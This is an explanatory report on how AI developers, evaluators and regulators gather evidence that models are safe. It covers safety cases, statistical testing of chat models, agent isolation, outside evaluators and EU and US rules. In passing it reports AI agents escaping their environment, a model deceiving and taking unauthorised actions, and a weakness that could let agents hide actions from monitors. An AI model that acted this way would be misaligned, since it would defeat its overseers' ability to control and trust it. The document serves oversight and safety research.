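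A developer that can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability may still be able to justify release by limiting who can use that ability. OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, so its case for release had to depend on such limits. Replaying a million ordinary conversations would add little to that case, because almost none of them would come from the people the limits are meant to stop.

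The claim about noticing failures concerns the developer's staff and software as much as the model. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors in place, and they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. A new incident in September is better evidence than a replay of a known one. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

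Stopping the model takes much less time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system OpenAI uses to halt research jobs. It cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, so most of the danger is in the minutes before anyone gives that instruction.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power present such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It connects a claim to the evidence, and a good one also states what doubt remains.

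In the earlier example, a short program stops an agent from deleting files outside one folder. The claim is that no such deletion will happen, and the argument is that the program checks every command the agent tries. The evidence could be a mathematical proof about the program and a record of failed attempts to get past it. The remaining doubt would cover commands that delete files in a way the program doesn't recognise, and any tools the operator adds later.

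Small doubts can add up. If an argument needs four premises and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is between 80 and 95 per cent, depending on how closely the doubts are related. A reader who checks each premise separately might find them all convincing and still overestimate the strength of the argument.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. For a chatbot, this might include the weights, the system prompt and the filters, but not the users. The engineers then describe the conditions in which the system has to be safe, which usually cover intended use rather than deliberate misuse. They do this work from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

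Long argues that it's unclear how well these methods work for advanced AI, because applying them raises unsolved scientific problems. One obvious difficulty is limiting the conditions of use. The maker of a delivery robot can restrict it to pavements in dry weather, but people can ask a general chatbot about almost anything, and many will deliberately misuse it.

### A worked example for a chat model

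Suppose a developer claims that a new chat model encourages self-harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 turns. Before testing the claim, the developer has to write down what counts as encouragement, with examples of borderline answers, so that the definition can't change after the results are known.

The next choice is the sample size. By the rule of three, 300,000 independent turns without a failure would support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. But a model with half the permitted failure rate would usually produce at least one failure in a sample of that size, so a developer with a good model would probably fail its own test. A larger sample can allow some failures:

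| Turns tested | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 1 million | 4 | 44% |
| 3 million | 20 | 92% |

The developer draws three million turns from recent conversations with the previous model, one from each conversation to keep them roughly independent, and has the new model write the replies. At 500 tokens each, the replies total 1.5 billion tokens.

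The developer could test far fewer turns if nearly all failures occur when the user has already mentioned self-harm. If one turn in 1,000 is of this kind, the developer could test only the 3,000 or so among the three million, and the failure rate among them would have to stay below 1 in 100. However, this would miss encouragement that appears in an unrelated conversation. Chowdhury and colleagues' catalogue includes a sexual advance in a reply about kitchen tiles, so there is good reason to test at least some of the other turns as well.

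The grader needs its own test. If it wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, people can read and discard the 3,000 or so false alarms in a few weeks. Missed failures are harder to find, because 10,000 random replies would contain only about 0.1 failures on average. The developer can give the grader 200 confirmed examples of encouragement and count how many it catches. If it catches 160, or 80 per cent, the maximum number of detected failures allowed in the main test falls from 20 to 15. The real catch rate could be lower, since the examples people collect are probably easier to recognise than the ones they overlook.

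None of these figures allows for differences between a replay and real use. OpenAI's replays typically missed the actual rate by a factor of 1.5, so a cautious developer would aim for an upper bound of about 0.67 per 100,000 instead of 1. That margin would still have been too small for the worst forecasts in that study.

Before release, the developer records its forecast, the grader's exact instructions and the result that would make it withdraw the model. After release, it uses the same grader on three million real turns spread over several weeks. Fifteen or fewer failures would support the claim at 95 per cent confidence, and 33 or more would contradict it. A count from 16 to 32 would be inconclusive, so the developer also has to decide in advance what to do in that case.

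Even a perfect result would not cover people who deliberately seek harmful answers, a new voice feature, harm that builds up over months of conversation, or any other kind of misbehaviour. In a service with 100 million turns a day, a rate just under the limit would mean almost 1,000 encouraging replies every day, and whether that is acceptable is not a statistical question.

### Evidence for agents

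An agent's failure rate is most naturally measured per task, and a single task may take hours. A developer that runs 3,000 realistic tasks and sees no failures can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If customers run 100,000 tasks a day, that still allows up to about 100 failures a day. A misplaced file and a deleted customer database each count as one failure, so the developer needs separate limits for minor and severe failures. For the most severe, it also needs controls that work when the agent misbehaves.

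OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gets more access, its own behaviour and the controls in the surrounding software matter more. Evidence from one stage may therefore not be enough for the next, even if the weights haven't changed.

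OpenAI now believes frontier models should be trained without live internet access. To check the isolation, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their environment or contact agents they should not be able to reach. If they all fail, this shows that the isolation can hold against those models, but the developer must repeat the test when it trains a more capable one.

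The company also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is easier to catch cheating if it states its plan in its reasoning. A developer that relies on reading an agent's reasoning needs this evidence for each new model, especially because OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

### Evidence for open weights

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts releasing a model's weights as a form of deployment, alongside access through the developer's servers. Releasing weights requires very different evidence, though, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the weights if it notices a failure. A low rate of misbehaviour describes only the version the developer tested.

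For serious misuse, the developer mostly has to rely on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, even after other people fine-tune it. The most direct test is to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach the level its own policy treats as high risk.

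This is much stronger evidence than a test of the ordinary assistant, but it becomes outdated as fine-tuning methods improve and computing gets cheaper. The developer should therefore test with more data and computing power than it expects an attacker to have.

A developer can also compare the fine-tuned model with open models that people can already download. If the new model adds little to what people can do with those, releasing it adds little risk. But this comparison can justify a series of releases that each add little risk and together add a lot, so the developer also needs an absolute limit on risk.

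### How training materials improve tests

Training materials can make tests of a model's behaviour more reliable, even if they may be a poor basis for predicting that behaviour directly. For example, they can reveal contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that a leaked benchmark becomes meaningless because developers can train on its questions.

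A tester who has the training data can search it for the test questions, then compare the model's score on the questions that leaked into the data with its score on the rest. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of the leaked questions correctly and 70 per cent of the others. If a fifth of the questions leaked, the published score would be 74 per cent, although 70 is a better estimate of its ability on new questions. The leaked questions might be easier, so the tester should also check how models that did not see them score on both sets. Searching for exact wording can miss translations and paraphrases.

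Outsiders can make this check on a fully open model such as Apertus, but not on Claude or GPT. For closed models, testers can keep the questions secret instead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale withheld the data so that models would not have been trained on it. The roughly 30 models it tested usually answered a question even when they had recognised that the information could be used for harm.

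A developer can also use training data and reward rules to choose what to test, without predicting precisely how the model will behave. A developer that trains a model in negotiation should check whether it lies to customers, and one that rewards thumbs-up ratings should check for flattery. Even obvious tests can be worth running, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released models with side effects of this kind.

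A developer can test checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared. Suppose the behaviour is absent from the first of 1,000 checkpoints, present in the last, and never disappears once it has appeared. The developer can then find where it began in at most ten tests by testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining range each time, and examine the data, tasks and rewards from that part of training. If the behaviour comes and goes, this method can miss where it first appeared, and the developer has to test more checkpoints.

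Another reason outside testers need checkpoints is that some of the most serious dangers may come from a model that a company is using internally before preparing it for release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has given outsiders some early checkpoints since GPT-4.

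### From a test result to a decision

Most large developers have a policy that connects test results to decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reviewed three early policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting deployment or development if protections were inadequate. The policies also called for tests during training and after deployment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind also sends plans to internal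 bodies once a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

A threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty in test results. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 of 100 attempts, and the policy sets the limit at 8 per cent. The measured rate is below the limit, but its 95 per cent upper bound is about 10 per cent. A developer that releases models unless tests show danger would release this one, while a developer that must first rule out danger would wait. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-6 Astra.

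Capability thresholds would also miss a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but less obedient. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its deception and unauthorised actions, so developers need release limits for these behaviours too.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The proposal applies to training because models can cause harm long before release, as they did at Hugging Face.

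In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz lists the main parts of the guidelines, which include reviews of training data and graders, stress tests, checks for evaluation awareness, and a rule against training on a model's written reasoning. Before a run, staff should imagine how it could go wrong and record their objections. After an incident, the developer should investigate the cause and publish what it learned.

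Under the guidelines, the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Performance reviews for the managers in charge of training should include safety. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects.

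OpenAI has begun to enforce part of this. Raj reports that every research job that runs an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and that Control Room blocks all requests if it stops working. These controls can prevent a job from starting without an approved safety case, but they can't ensure that the safety case is sound.

Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, since the people OpenAI names are all senior managers. He wants developers to record an incident whenever a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard blocks it. This would give them much more evidence, because blocked attempts will usually outnumber successful ones.

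### What outside evaluators can see

The four organisations that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 have different tasks and different access. ITPro and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the arrangements:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access or output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour and records of changes to training |
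| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a test of monitors planned | checkpoints, samples of training and test transcripts, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after post-training | an assessment of what is missing or could be better |
| Goodfire | the internals of models during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

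Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts means little if monitors would miss them. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which outsiders try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer.

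Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

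Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues that the agreements fall well short of this. She notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo's staff can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't already approved.

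The missing messages matter because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, but nobody connected them in time. An evaluator who had every checkpoint but couldn't see staff discussions could miss that kind of failure.

More access still wouldn't guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluators' findings useful now that companies have promised to let them in. Access did produce findings in a pilot that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from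 monitors.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The pilot is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find problems the company missed, but weak evidence that the monitors now work.

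Evaluators can also find it difficult to stay independent of developers. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers provide the access and computing it needs. NPR reports that evaluators face an uneven balance of power and possible conflicts of interest. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can choose a different evaluator next time, unless a law or binding agreement prevents it.

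Evaluators can also assess companies rather than individual models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the assessment at regular intervals, whether or not a release is due. This schedule is well suited to assessing risks from internal use. However, the developers again approved which private information METR could publish.

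### What the rules ask for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it fail, and document this testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. No official has to approve the model before release.

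The EU's code of practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Providers that sign the code write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. Of these rules, the code comes closest to a safety case, although the provider judges its own case first and can release the model without waiting for the Office to agree.

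California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played. Because the law doesn't set a test that every model must pass, a developer can satisfy much of it with a weak framework. If it publishes strong commitments, however, it can break the law by ignoring them.

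OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European rules. It applies to OpenAI's released models. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks from models evading oversight.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports from January 2027, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state has also started its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly, so the programme can't check unreleased models, though it could find problems the developer missed once customers have the model.

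The US federal government has a voluntary testing scheme that covers only cyber capabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the scheme in June 2026 and that officials had finalised it by August. Government agencies use a classified test to decide which models are capable enough for the scheme to cover. They then ask the developer for access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to its first trusted partners.

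The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, because these centres don't depend on money from AI developers.

| Rule | Disclosure | Testing | Proof of safety |
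|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | serious incidents, to the authorities | required | no approval needed |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | report on each model, to the AI Office | required of those who sign | developer must justify the remaining risk |
| California | public framework and model reports | according to the developer's framework | none |
| New York, from 2027 | public framework and model reports, incidents within 72 hours | according to the developer's framework | none |
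| US federal scheme (voluntary) | results not public | cyber capabilities only | none |

The White House accord of September 2026 added promises to monitor models and work with an outside auditor, but these are voluntary too.

### Approval on the model of medicines

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed that powerful AI should need approval, as medicines do. A drug company can't sell a drug until a regulator accepts its evidence from trials. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator could refuse approval if a test was too small or too easy for the model to recognise as a test, whereas today the developer can decide that such a test was good enough.

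*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related proposal, modelled on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous germs. US agencies would define hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. This would settle in advance some questions that a regulator would otherwise have to decide for each model.

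One objection is that a drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated purpose, while people use a language model for almost anything. Operators also change its instructions and tools, and developers often update the weights. Reviewing every change would cause long delays, but a regulator that ignored small updates would have missed the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. A regulator could approve a model only for certain uses, as drug regulators do, but it would be hard to stop people from using a general chatbot for other purposes.

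In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Approval would therefore depend on unprincipled judgements, made under great pressure to let development continue. Companies might carry on much as before, but with official approval. Hinton's supporters could reply that a regulator should refuse approval when the evidence is inadequate, but Westover worries that a real regulator wouldn't.

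He also argues that blocking dangerous releases may come too late. A company's research can be stolen before it releases anything, and waiting until a model is nearly dangerous works only if development can stop quickly. The Hugging Face attack supports part of this objection because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. A regulator with power over training as well as release could deal with some of these dangers, but it would need far more access to companies' laboratories than drug regulators normally have.

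Approval would work best for narrow claims that developers already know how to test. A regulator could require the self-harm study in the worked example, check the grader and compare the forecast with real use. The regulator would have much less evidence for judging a developer's claim that a highly capable agent would never try to escape its controls.
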